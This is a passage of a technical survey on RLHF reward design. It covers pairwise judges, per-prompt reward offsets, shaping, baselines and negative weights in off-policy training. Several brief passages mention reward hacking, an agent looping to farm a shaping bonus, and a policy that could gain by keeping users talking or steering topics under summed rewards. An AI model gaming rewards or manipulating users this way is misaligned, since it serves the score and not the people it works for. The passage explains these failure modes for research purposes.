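Another way to reduce computation is to use comparisons only when training the judge. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that reads one response, writes a critique and outputs a score. The training data are pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The judge scores each response four times, and the method compares each score with the other response's average. Suppose the chosen response gets 8, 7, 7 and 5, and the rejected one gets 7, 6, 6 and 5. The rejected response averages 6, so the judge receives +1 for the chosen response's 8 and both 7s, and −1 for its 5. The chosen response averages 6.75, so the judge receives −1 for the rejected response's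 7 and +1 for each of its other scores. GRPO then makes the critiques and scores that received +1 more likely.

On two benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 77.1%, compared with 77.7% for a pairwise judge and 71.6% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. Unlike a rank, its score for a response doesn't depend on the rest of the group. But the training compares only responses to the same prompt, so C(x) is still undetermined. Any agreement between the scales for different prompts has to come from what the language model learned about scoring before this training.

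Song and colleagues then used the judge to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, which raised the policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, from 47.9% to 54.0%. Accuracy was lower with RRM, a pairwise judge that needed 32 comparisons for every eight responses. Averaging four scores per response used as much computation as the pairwise judges and raised accuracy to 56.6%, higher than with RM-R1, another pairwise judge. With one score per response, judging took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for RM-R1. Training the judge took 22 extra hours but later saved 61.

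These savings are relative to judges that compare each response with several others. For eight responses, BRPO would need seven comparisons, while IRPM needs eight evaluations. Song and colleagues point out that no one has measured how much performance BRPO loses by using a single reference, but they don't test BRPO either.

### Pairwise judging in laboratory training runs

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA used a pairwise judge to train a released model. Each step had 128 prompts with 16 responses per prompt, so comparing all pairs would have taken 15,360 judge calls. The developers instead arranged the responses to each prompt in a circle and compared only neighbours, which took 2,048 calls. Each response came first in one comparison and second in the other, which helped offset position bias.

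The judge also scored both responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the reward was the average of a response's two scores. The judge's verdict on which response was better was used only to break ties, but the adjustment could be large. If both responses scored 4 and the judge ranked the first one clearly higher, with a 2 on its six-point scale, the scores became 5.5 and 2.5. That put them 3 points apart, while untied scores of 4 and 3 stayed 1 point apart.

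Three months later, NVIDIA went back to comparing all pairs for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), to get a better training signal.

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) adapted BRPO to train a model with 235 billion parameters. The judge lists the differences between a response and the reference, chooses weighted criteria based on those differences, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. Training took about five days. Judging used 128 GPUs and took 45% of the time in each step, compared with 33% for generating the responses.

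In a controlled comparison, the policy averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks with this reward, 69.4 when the judge scored responses one at a time, and 68.4 with a scalar reward model. Most of the gain over the scalar model came from JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The EQ-Bench score fell by a point.

### A group of bad responses still has a winner

Subtracting 10 points from the scores of A, K, B and C leaves all the verdicts the same, so the update makes the best of four terrible responses more likely. The average reward is still one half, and it would stay there whether the policy improved, stalled or got worse, so plotting it during training doesn't measure progress.

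The update has the same limitation with an ordinary reward model, because GRPO subtracts the group mean and so favours the least bad response in a poor group. This can make training unstable. *Open Rubric System* trained a model to edit its judge's guidelines, and most of the edits were failures. Training was unstable with standard GRPO and steadier with updates on only the best 4 of 32 attempts.

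With self-comparison, the average reward no longer shows whether the model is improving during training. With a scalar reward model and a fixed set of prompts, the offsets C(x) don't change during training, so a rising average means that the reward model scores the new responses higher, although reward hacking can also cause this. NVIDIA's helpfulness scores keep some of this information, because the judge can give low scores to a whole group of poor responses. The *Open Rubric System* reward includes absolute checks, such as whether a response keeps to a word limit. If every response fails a check, all their rewards fall by the same amount, but this affects the update only if the algorithm doesn't subtract the group mean.

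The usual solution is to train with a reference that changes with the model and measure progress against a fixed one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues saved their policy every 100 steps, compared each saved version's responses with fixed GPT-4o responses on 500 separate prompts, and kept the version that did best. Jia and colleagues tracked progress with the separate reward model they used to score their test.

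Reference responses from a fixed policy also become less useful as the model in training improves. In the Nash learning experiments, the policy trained by pure self-play and the one trained only against the initial policy scored similarly against the initial policy, but the second did far worse against the RLHF policy. Developers therefore need to add references from stronger policies as the model improves, while keeping some of the old ones. Comparing each version only with the one before it can fail completely when preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example with three groups of people, a policy that switches from response 1 to 2, then to 3, then back to 1 beats its predecessor two-thirds of the time at every step but ends up where it started.

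## When the zero point of the reward changes what is learned

Pairwise comparisons leave a constant C(x) undetermined for each prompt, but under standard conditions that constant doesn't affect what the policy learns on average. A reward of −8 has the same effect as a reward of 2 if every other reward for that prompt is also 10 points lower. When those conditions fail, lowering every reward by 10 points can produce a policy that stops early or never finishes.

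### Why a shift usually cancels

If we add C(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x, the training objective becomes

E[r(x,y) + C(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + E[C(x)]

The last term is an average over prompts, and the policy does not affect which prompts are sampled. The term is therefore the same for every policy, so the shift does not change which policy is best. This holds even if the network cannot represent the exact optimum.

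Adding C(x) to every reward for prompt x leaves the exact optimum unchanged. In the formula, the shift multiplies each exp(r(x,y)/β) and their weighted sum Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), so this factor cancels. With β = 1, subtracting 10 from the scores of A, B and C shrinks their exponentials from 7.39, 1 and 0.37 to 0.00034, 0.000045 and 0.000017, but A's share of the total remains 0.84.

Training approaches this optimum through updates from sampled responses, and the shift adds C(x) · ∇ log π(y|x) to each one. Averaged over responses that the policy itself generates, the addition is

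Σ π(y|x) · C(x) · ∇ log π(y|x) = C(x) · Σ ∇π(y|x) = C(x) · ∇ Σ π(y|x) = C(x) · ∇1 = 0

where each sum runs over all responses y. The first step uses ∇ log π = ∇π/π, and the last uses the fact that probabilities always add up to 1. The proof needs the responses to come from the current policy, so a shift can matter in off-policy training.

A negative reward is therefore not a punishment in itself. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Leaving out the KL penalty, the average update to the logit of response y is

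π(y|x) · (r(x,y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward on that prompt. If A, B and C are equally likely, their average updates are +0.56, −0.11 and −0.44, whether their scores are 2, 0 and −1 or −8, −10 and −11. In the second case, a sample of A does make A less likely. But samples of B and C lower their own probabilities by more, and A gains from those.

### A flipped sign

Unlike shifting the zero point, multiplying every reward by −1 reverses every difference between responses. With β = 1 and equal initial probabilities, the best policy would then produce C 71% of the time and A 4% of the time.

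Ziegler and colleagues accidentally flipped the sign of the reward with a code change while training a model to continue stories in a positive, happy way. This would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was trained toward low scores while the penalty kept its English fluent. Labelers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest letting any labeler halt a training run, as Toyota workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

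### Noise without a baseline

The second proof covers the average update but not how much individual updates vary. For example, a policy with two responses and a single logit θ might choose the better response with probability σ(θ). At θ = 0, the two responses are equally likely. Sampling the better one changes θ in proportion to 0.5 times its reward, and sampling the worse one changes θ in proportion to −0.5 times its reward.

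| Rewards (better, worse) | Update from the better response | Update from the worse response | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 101, 100 | 50.5 | −50 | 0.25 | 2,525 |
| −99, −100 | −49.5 | 50 | 0.25 | 2,475 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Estimating the mean gradient to the same precision takes about 40,000 times as many samples with rewards of 101 and 100 as with rewards of 1 and 0. Training with few samples can therefore favor the worse response. With the larger rewards and a step size of 0.1, one sample of the worse response moves θ from 0 to −5 and raises that response's probability from 50% to 99.3%. The policy will then rarely generate the better response, so it has little chance to recover.

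A good baseline prevents this. GRPO subtracts the group mean r̄, so the shift cancels in every update, since (rᵢ + C(x)) − (r̄ + C(x)) = rᵢ − r̄. In PPO, the shift cancels only after the critic has learned each prompt's offset. A single baseline shared by all prompts is not enough. If one prompt has rewards of 5.5 and 4.5 and another has −4.5 and −5.5, the overall mean is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. The variance of the update on each prompt is then 6.25, a hundred times that in the first row of the table.

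### Choosing samples across prompts

Some methods skip the policy gradient and instead generate many responses, keep those with the highest scores and fine-tune the model on them. C(x) cancels when the developer compares responses to the same prompt, but it can change which responses are kept when the developer pools responses to different prompts.

If a developer pools the earlier tax answers A, B and C with poems D and E, the two highest-scoring responses are both poems. Subtracting 10 from the poems' scores makes A and B the top two. The offsets therefore determine whether the model trains on poems or tax answers, and pooling works only if they happen to carry information about quality, as they did for Modrzejewski and Radzikowski. Keeping the best response to each prompt selects A and D with or without the subtraction. A non-linear transformation of raw scores also depends on the offset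 C(x).

### Unfinished responses

Models normally end a response with a special end-of-text token, but sometimes they reach the length limit first. Reward models are trained on finished responses, so their scores for unfinished ones are unreliable, and developers often replace those scores with a fixed reward. Adding C(x) to the reward model's scores then changes the rewards of finished responses only, which violates the assumption in both proofs that the rewards of all responses to a prompt shift equally.

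Suppose finished responses score between −4 and −2 and unfinished ones get 0. The policy then learns not to finish. If we add 10 to the reward model's scores, finished responses get 6 to 8 while unfinished ones still get 0, so the policy learns to finish. Suppose also that the initial policy leaves 5% of its responses unfinished and every finished response scores −3 before the shift. The best policy then leaves 51% unfinished with β = 1 and more than 95% with β = 0.5. After the shift, the best policy with β = 1 leaves about one response in 21,000 unfinished.

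Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any story continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens, and to any summary without a line break between its 55th and 75th. The labelers had seen only texts with the required full stop or line break. Rewards were normalised so that −1 was one standard deviation below the initial policy's average over all prompts. But on any prompt where continuations with the full stop scored below −1, a continuation without it would have received a higher reward.

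*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues with open models, and also used a score of −1 for responses without an end-of-text token. The reward model's loss applies only to its output at that token, so its outputs at earlier tokens are not trained to mean anything. Those earlier outputs were almost always negative. In one example summary, they range from −7.04 to 0.24, while the actual score, at the end-of-text token, is 0.65.

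They also describe a common cause of responses that never end. Programmers often use the end-of-text token to pad the texts in a batch to the same length. Supervised training ignores padding, so the model never learns to stop. When they used a separate padding token, their final models always learned to end their summaries.

A safer penalty is set relative to the other scores for the same prompt. For example, a developer could give an unfinished response one point less than the lowest-scoring finished response in its group. If the rewards are win probabilities, a reward of 0 for unfinished responses is safe on every prompt, because no finished response can score below 0.

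### Rewards at every step and discounting

So far each response has received one reward, but a model that acts over many steps, for instance by calling a series of tools, may receive a reward at each step. Adding a constant c to each of these rewards changes the total for an episode of T steps by cT, and T depends partly on the policy.

Suppose a model can solve a problem in 5 steps or 20, for a total reward of 1 either way. If we add a constant c = −0.1 to the reward at each step, the totals become 0.5 and −1, so the short solution is better. If c = 0.1, they become 1.5 and 3, so the long solution is better. If every step has a negative reward, a model that can end the episode without solving the problem may do so immediately.

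Discounting makes the zero point matter even if the only reward comes at the end. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 per token, a final score of −2 is worth −1.21 after 50 tokens and −0.27 after 200, so a policy that expects a bad score does better by delaying it. Adding 10 to every score turns the −2 into 8, which is worth 4.84 after 50 tokens and 1.07 after 200, so shorter responses are favoured. A negative reward at every step, by contrast, favours ending early. Ziegler and colleagues set γ to 1, which removes the effect of discounting on the final score.

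### Potential-based shaping

Researchers in reinforcement learning met this problem long before language models, because they often added bonuses to guide an agent towards a distant goal. One simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for progress towards its goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified which bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged.

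Call everything that the next decision depends on the state, s. For a language model, this is the prompt and the tokens written so far. Give each state a number Φ(s), its potential. Moving from s to s′ then earns an additional reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_N after N steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the discounted total of these additional rewards is

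γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every episode from the same start has the same Φ(s₀), so that term cannot affect which policy is best. Without discounting, a loop back to the same state earns no added reward, so the cyclist has no reason to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the environment, no other kind of added reward is sure to preserve the best policy.

Adding the constant C(x) is a special case. If the potential is −C(x) at the prompt and 0 at every later state, the additional reward is C(x) on the first token and 0 afterwards, which does not change the optimal policy for any γ. If the developer adds C(x) to the last token instead, as happens when a reward model scores the whole response, it contributes γᴺ⁻¹C(x) to the return, which depends on the response length N unless γ = 1.

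Shaping can also change what the agent learns when a final state has a nonzero potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the agent learns to choose the state with no reward. Grześ had earlier proposed withholding the additional reward on the final step, but the same problem can then arise one step earlier. The solution is to set the final state's potential, Φ(s_N), to 0 wherever an episode stops.

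If a developer gives an agent shaped rewards for partial progress and ends the episode after a fixed number of steps, the potential of the final state must also count as 0. The agent then loses the shaping reward it has accumulated. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

### How much different data reveal about the reward

Potential shaping also describes what a developer cannot learn from preference data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data exactly the same, even with unlimited data:

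| Data | Changes that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Exact total reward of each complete episode | Shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Shaping with one potential shared by all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | None |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete episodes | As for noisy ones, plus multiplication by a positive number, and perhaps others |

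None of these data determine the reward for steps that can never occur. The noisy comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, with total reward as the score.

In the second row, judges can compare episodes with different starting states, so only one constant is left undetermined. Sun and colleagues got the same result for comparisons across prompts. If judges compare only responses to the same prompt, each starting state has its own undetermined potential, which is the same C(x) as before.

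In the third row, comparisons do fix the zero point because the fragments include an empty one, whose total reward is 0 by definition. Comparing a single step with the empty fragment shows whether the step is better than nothing. People who compare two chatbot responses aren't asked whether either response is better than nothing.

Noise helps because we can infer how far apart two totals are from how often a judge ranks them wrongly. Without mistakes, we would learn only their order. Skalse and colleagues point out that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. Real judges also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to the size of the difference, as the typo example showed.

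Whether an undetected change in the reward does harm depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping doesn't affect a policy trained with a bonus for randomness, a close relative of the KL-penalised policy. Noisy comparisons therefore contain enough information to train such a policy. Multiplying the reward by 2 does change the policy, much as halving β would. These guarantees hold only in the environment where the data came from. If the consequences of actions change, and the reward depends on what happens next, the learned reward for the affected actions can be essentially anything.

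### Advantages mistaken for rewards

All of these results assume that judges compare total rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people judge something else. For example, two clips might each show an agent taking two steps in a maze where every step gives a reward of −1. Both clips total −2, but the agent moves towards the exit in one and away from it in the other. A judge who added up rewards would have no preference, but most people would surely pick the clip where the agent moves towards the exit.

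In their account, judges compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. This shortfall, the regret, is 0 for the first clip. It is 4 for the second, which wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. The score fitted to such judgements approximates the optimal advantage:

A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s, and Q*(s,a) is the highest it can expect if it first takes action a. An action's advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one.

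If a developer mistakes the optimal advantage for a reward, the agent's rewards are never positive, but the best policy stays the same. The highest total the agent can reach from any state is 0, which it reaches by always taking the best action. The optimal advantage is the original reward after potential shaping with Φ = V*. It already includes each action's effect on future reward, so the agent could choose the action with the highest advantage without any reinforcement learning.

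Knox and colleagues consider clips of equal length, so adding a constant to the score of every step leaves the probability of each judgement unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't fix the best action's score at 0. When episodes can vary in length, the position of the zero point determines whether the agent seeks or avoids the end. If some loop through the environment has a positive total, an agent without discounting can circle it forever for unlimited reward. If every loop has a negative total, the agent heads for an exit even when the right behaviour is to continue. In 1,080 runs, the sign of the best loop's total was highly predictive of whether training on these scores did better or worse than simply choosing the highest-scoring action.

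They add clips that continue past the end of an episode, where the agent stays in a final state and every step has a reward of 0, which gives the comparisons a fixed point. In 30 small grid worlds, these clips moved the best action's score closer to 0, though not all the way. Agents trained on the scores as rewards did much better, while results hardly changed for agents that picked the highest-scoring action. Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem partly explains why earlier researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, made every episode the same length.

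The judges in these experiments were simulations that followed the regret model exactly, so the results don't show how people judge. The evidence about people comes from earlier work by the same group, where the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better than total reward did.

The argument explains why chatbot developers using RLHF can usually train each response to maximise its own score and ignore the rest of the conversation, if that score is an advantage. Choosing the best response at each turn is then correct, because the judges have already allowed for what follows. The practice is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since rewards are meant to be added up over time.

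If a developer added up the scores over a conversation, the constants would again affect what the policy learns. If typical scores were positive, each extra turn would typically raise the total, so the policy would gain by keeping the user talking. The offsets C(x) would also stop cancelling, because the prompt for the second turn includes the first response, and the policy can therefore influence C(x). If prompts about poetry had offsets 10 points higher than prompts about tax, a response that steered the user from tax to poetry would gain 10 points without being any better.

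## What negative weights do to the policy

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the average policy gradient unchanged only if the current policy generated the responses. Developers often reuse older responses, or keep generating while training continues, because a reward can be slow to arrive. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) mentions waits of minutes or hours when the reward comes from running code, browsing the web or asking people. With such off-policy data, the constant changes what the policy learns because it determines which responses get a negative weight, where the weight is the number that multiplies ∇ log π(y|x) after any baseline has been subtracted.

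### Pulling and pushing

A positive weight pulls probability towards a response that the developer has in hand. A negative weight pushes probability away from one, and that probability has to go somewhere. Suppose again that the policy has one logit for each response. An update with weight w and step size 1 changes the logits by

w · (1 − π(y)) for the sampled response y

−w · π(z) for every other response z

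If three responses have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the first gets a weight of −1, the new probabilities are 44%, 44% and 12%. The second response gains 14 points and the third only 2, though neither was sampled and the third may be better. A negative weight therefore moves probability mostly to the other responses that were already likely. This works well if the policy's second most likely response is usually good.

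### Fixed data and the missing zero

Let μ(y|x) be the distribution that produced the data. Adding c to every reward adds the following to the average update:

Σ μ(y|x) · c · ∇ log π(y|x) = c · ∇ Σ μ(y|x) log π(y|x)

The last sum is the average log-probability of the data, which supervised fine-tuning maximises. A positive c therefore trains the policy to imitate the data, while a negative c pushes it away from the data, including the good responses. If μ is the current policy, the gradient of this sum is zero, so the constant cancels as before.

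Pairwise comparisons leave the reward for each prompt undetermined up to a constant C(x). Without a baseline, two reward models that agree on every comparison could therefore have opposite effects on a given prompt, with one training the policy to make the responses in the data more likely and the other training it to make them less likely.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain A and B equally often but never C. A has a reward of −1 and B a reward of −2. Starting from equal probabilities, the policy ends up as follows:

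| Constant added | Weight on A | Weight on B | Final A | Final B | Final C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the first row, training maximises −½ log π(A) − log π(B). This has no finite maximum, because each halving of π(A) adds 0.35. With a step size of 1, C's probability rises from 33% to 51%, 74% and 92% in three steps, although nobody has scored C. After that, every step lowers A's logit by about 0.5 and B's by about 1. A policy that learned from its own responses would hardly ever produce A or B by then, so these updates would shrink towards zero.

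The policy doesn't end up producing C from every starting point. If it already produces B 95% of the time, training with the same weights makes it produce only B, the worst response in the data.

Adding 3 to both rewards changes the objective to log π(A) + ½ log π(B), which is highest when π(A) = 2/3 and π(B) = 1/3. If π(A) rises above 2/3, the next update lowers it. Adding 10 is also stable, but the policy then mostly copies the data and hardly distinguishes A from B. Adding 1.5 is the same as subtracting the mean reward. Here it favors the better response, but log π(B) still falls without limit.

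### Lowering the baseline

Arnal and colleagues study what happens when the weight is r − V, for different values of the baseline V. They assume one logit per response and data that include every possible response. If V is below the data's mean reward, the policy converges to one whose average reward is at least as high as the data's, and it keeps a range of responses. If V equals the mean, the policy generally collapses onto the single response with the largest value of

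μ(y) · (r(y) − V)

Above the mean, the outcome can depend on the starting policy and can be worse than the data.

The collapse at the mean can select the wrong response because the formula depends on how common each response is. Suppose an excellent response with a reward of 2 makes up 10% of the data, a good one with a reward of 1 makes up 60%, and a poor one with a reward of −1 makes up 30%. The mean is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.15 for the excellent response, 0.30 for the good one and −0.45 for the poor one. The policy ends up producing only the good response, so fresh data sampled from it will never include the excellent one.

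With V = −1, the policy instead converges to 20% excellent and 80% good. If the developer then collects new data from that policy and repeats the process, the excellent response reaches 91% after ten rounds. An even lower V is safe but slow. With V = −10, the excellent response reaches only 27% after ten rounds.

For language models, Arnal and colleagues suggest subtracting each prompt's mean reward before applying the offset, because a single V could be below the mean on one prompt and above it on another. Subtracting the mean also removes C(x) from a reward learned from comparisons.

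They report that fine-tuning Llama 8B and Qwen 3B on reasoning tasks confirmed the advantage of a low baseline. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), by another group, compared the method with GRPO in off-policy training. The method averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics tests, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher on four of them, including by 9 points on MATH500, and lower on the three drawn from the AMC and AIME competitions.

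The sign of the offset needs checking in each account of this method. Arnal and colleagues write the weight as r − mean − δ and recommend a negative δ, which puts the baseline below the mean. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, equivalently write the baseline as the mean minus a positive number. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, write it as the mean plus δ and list the method among those that favour pushing failures down. A positive δ would raise the baseline, which is the opposite of what Arnal and colleagues advise. Bad results for a raised baseline are therefore not evidence against a lowered one.

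### Letting the push fade

A baseline equal to the lowest reward removes all the negative weights, but the worst responses then have a weight of zero and the policy learns nothing from them directly. With an even lower baseline, it imitates them. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, keep the negative weights and shrink them as the response becomes unlikely. A response with a positive reward keeps its full weight, while a negative weight is multiplied by

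min(π(y|x)/μ(y|x), 1)

If the policy is now a tenth as likely to produce a bad response as the distribution that generated it, the push away from that response has a tenth of its original strength. In the example with rewards of −1 and −2, the objective becomes −π(A) − 2π(B) once both responses are rarer than in the data, and this can't exceed 0. The taper therefore stops the endless pushing, but the policy still moves to C because nothing in the data counts against C.

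Le Roux and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems, and a program scored each solution as +1 or −1. They trained on this fixed set once, with no baseline and no KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE, which uses the untapered weights, improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions were too malformed to contain an answer. PPO made little progress because it ignores responses whose probability has changed a lot. The tapered method kept improving and finished well above a version trained only on the correct solutions.

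Wrong answers were worth collecting. In a later experiment with several rounds of training, the researchers kept only the first correct solution out of 64 for each problem and filled the rest of the training set with wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they sampled solutions at random.

They also varied the baseline and found that accuracy peaked when correct solutions carried about 10–20% of the total weight, measured before tapering. If half the dataset is correct, subtracting a baseline of 0.6 produces a 20% share, with a weight of 0.4 for each correct solution and −1.6 for each wrong one. Subtracting the mean always produces a 50% share. The best baseline was therefore above the mean, while Arnal and colleagues recommend one below it. The taper probably explains the difference, because it makes large negative weights much less dangerous.

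In *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much negative weight can be used in training on fixed data without a taper. Suppose 60% of the successes and 30% of the failures in a dataset use one method of solution, and the rest use a second. Training on the successes alone gives a policy that uses the first method 60% of the time. If the failures have half the total weight of the successes, the policy settles at 90%, a higher share than in either group. When that ratio exceeds 4/7, there is no finite balance, and training keeps pushing the second method's probability towards zero. If the failures outweigh the successes, no balance is stable for any dataset. The best settings of Le Roux and colleagues had a ratio between 4 and 9, far above this limit.

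Weights that sum to zero may still have unequal effects. *ASymPO* (2026) measures a response's contribution to the loss as its weight times its average negative log-probability per token. If that average is 0.5 for a success and 2 for a failure, the failure contributes four times as much, even with weights of +1 and −1. This imbalance can destabilise training when the responses come from an older version of the policy than the one being updated.

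Huo and colleagues' remedy leaves a negative weight unchanged until the response's negative log-probability under the current policy passes a threshold, then shrinks it exponentially. The rationale is that the policy benefits from correcting failures close to what it would write, but gains nothing more from correcting ones it would never write. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a similar finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

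In a simulated task with continuous actions, removing the remote failures prevented collapse, but removing the nearby ones didn't. That result may not transfer to text, because the push grows with distance for continuous actions, whereas the push on a token's logit can never exceed the size of the weight. The test on text used a model with 0.5 billion parameters and Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. The new method solved 15.7% of puzzles within eight attempts, compared with 14.4% for both the lowered baseline and a variant of the tapered method. Training on successes alone reached 14.0% in a preliminary comparison with two runs per setting, so any gain over ignoring failures was at most a point or two.

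### A lowered baseline as pessimism

Cao and colleagues ask when an update on old data leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A KL penalty makes this possible. At the optimum in this reference's first worked example, the penalised reward was 1.07 for all three responses. Subtracting the mean penalised reward therefore gives every response a weight of zero, whatever distribution the data came from.

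Among the updates studied, the only alternative is to multiply each weight by the full ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x). For a long response, this is a product of hundreds of ratios, one per token, and its variance typically grows exponentially with length. Without a KL penalty, the group mean alone does not keep the optimum in place. The result also requires the model's own tokens to fully determine what comes next, which is true when it writes text but not when it calls a tool with unpredictable output.

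If the data omit some responses, keeping the optimum in place isn't enough to determine the policy. In the earlier example with A and B, suppose the rewards are −1 and −2, β = 1, and the initial probabilities are equal. Both weights are zero whenever A is 2.7 times as likely as B. This ratio can hold whether C's probability is 1% or 99%, so the data don't determine it. Lowering the baseline by δ adds imitation of the data with strength δ, which reduces C's probability.

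Cao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to choosing the best policy against the most pessimistic reward model that still fits the data reasonably well. Because of this pessimism, their guarantee no longer requires the data to cover what every candidate policy might write, as it does with the plain mean. With the lowered baseline, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if other candidates would write things nobody has scored.

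The offset in Cao and colleagues' theorem shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. With 10,000 prompts, 16 responses each, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, it is about 0.005. Their argument is purely theoretical and gives little guidance on the best offset for a real model. Arnal and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main analysis, so the two theories support a lowered baseline under different assumptions.

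### Training on failures alone

When the policy generates its own training data, negative weights are much safer. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight solutions per problem. One version learned only from correct solutions, with a weight of +1, and another only from wrong ones, with a weight of −1. They then measured the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts was correct:

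| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weights of +0.1 and −1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never received a positive weight did almost as well on the first attempt as one trained with GRPO, and it kept the variety that helps over many attempts. Training on correct solutions alone lost some of that variety. (The AIME figures for 256 attempts differ by only a few problems.)

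Zhu and colleagues explain this by looking at individual updates. Penalizing a wrong token moves its probability to other tokens that were already likely, and these updates stop once the model stops making mistakes. Rewarding a correct solution makes every alternative less likely, including other correct ones. The researchers suggest that penalizing mistakes suits models that already have strong knowledge, such as the Qwen models they used.

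The size of the difference is still puzzling. Training on correct solutions gives correct and wrong solutions weights of 1 and 0, while training on wrong ones gives them weights of 0 and −1. These weights differ by a constant, so with fresh responses the average update should be the same. Part of the answer may be that the researchers made several updates from each batch, so the later ones were slightly off-policy. This would make the first version imitate its own samples a little and the second move away from them. Noise may matter too. On a problem the model always solves, the first version still reinforces whichever solutions it happens to sample, while the second makes no update.

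Decugis and colleagues ran a larger comparison on programming problems, using models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They kept the weights on correct programs fixed and scaled the weights on failures up or down. When they scaled the failure weights down, the policy's outputs quickly became less varied. Scaling them up sped up progress at first, but accuracy later declined, the success rate over 100 attempts fell, and ordinary GRPO caught up.

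They traced the decline to the network's final layer, which accounted for up to 90% of the total change in weights in the smaller model. Failed programs have little in common, so most of their pushes cancelled, leaving one shared direction that suppressed tokens unrelated to code. Their method starts with equal weights and strengthens the pushes only after output variety falls below a target. It reached its best first-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed scheme on the smaller model and 2,000 steps earlier on the larger one. Zhu and colleagues' finding that failures alone preserve variety may therefore hold only for some tasks or lengths of training.

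### Right-or-wrong rewards and learned preferences

All these experiments on language models used mathematics, code or puzzles, where a program could check the answer, so a weight of −1 marks a wrong response. With a reward learned from comparisons, even an excellent response can get a negative weight. The theorems about baselines apply to any numerical reward, but the finding that correct solutions should carry 10–20% of the weight has no clear equivalent when no threshold separates success from failure.

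The harm from a mistaken reward also depends on the sign of the weight. If a reward model wrongly gives a response a positive weight, the policy moves towards a text that the developer can read, whereas a negative weight on a good response moves the policy towards texts that may not be in the data.

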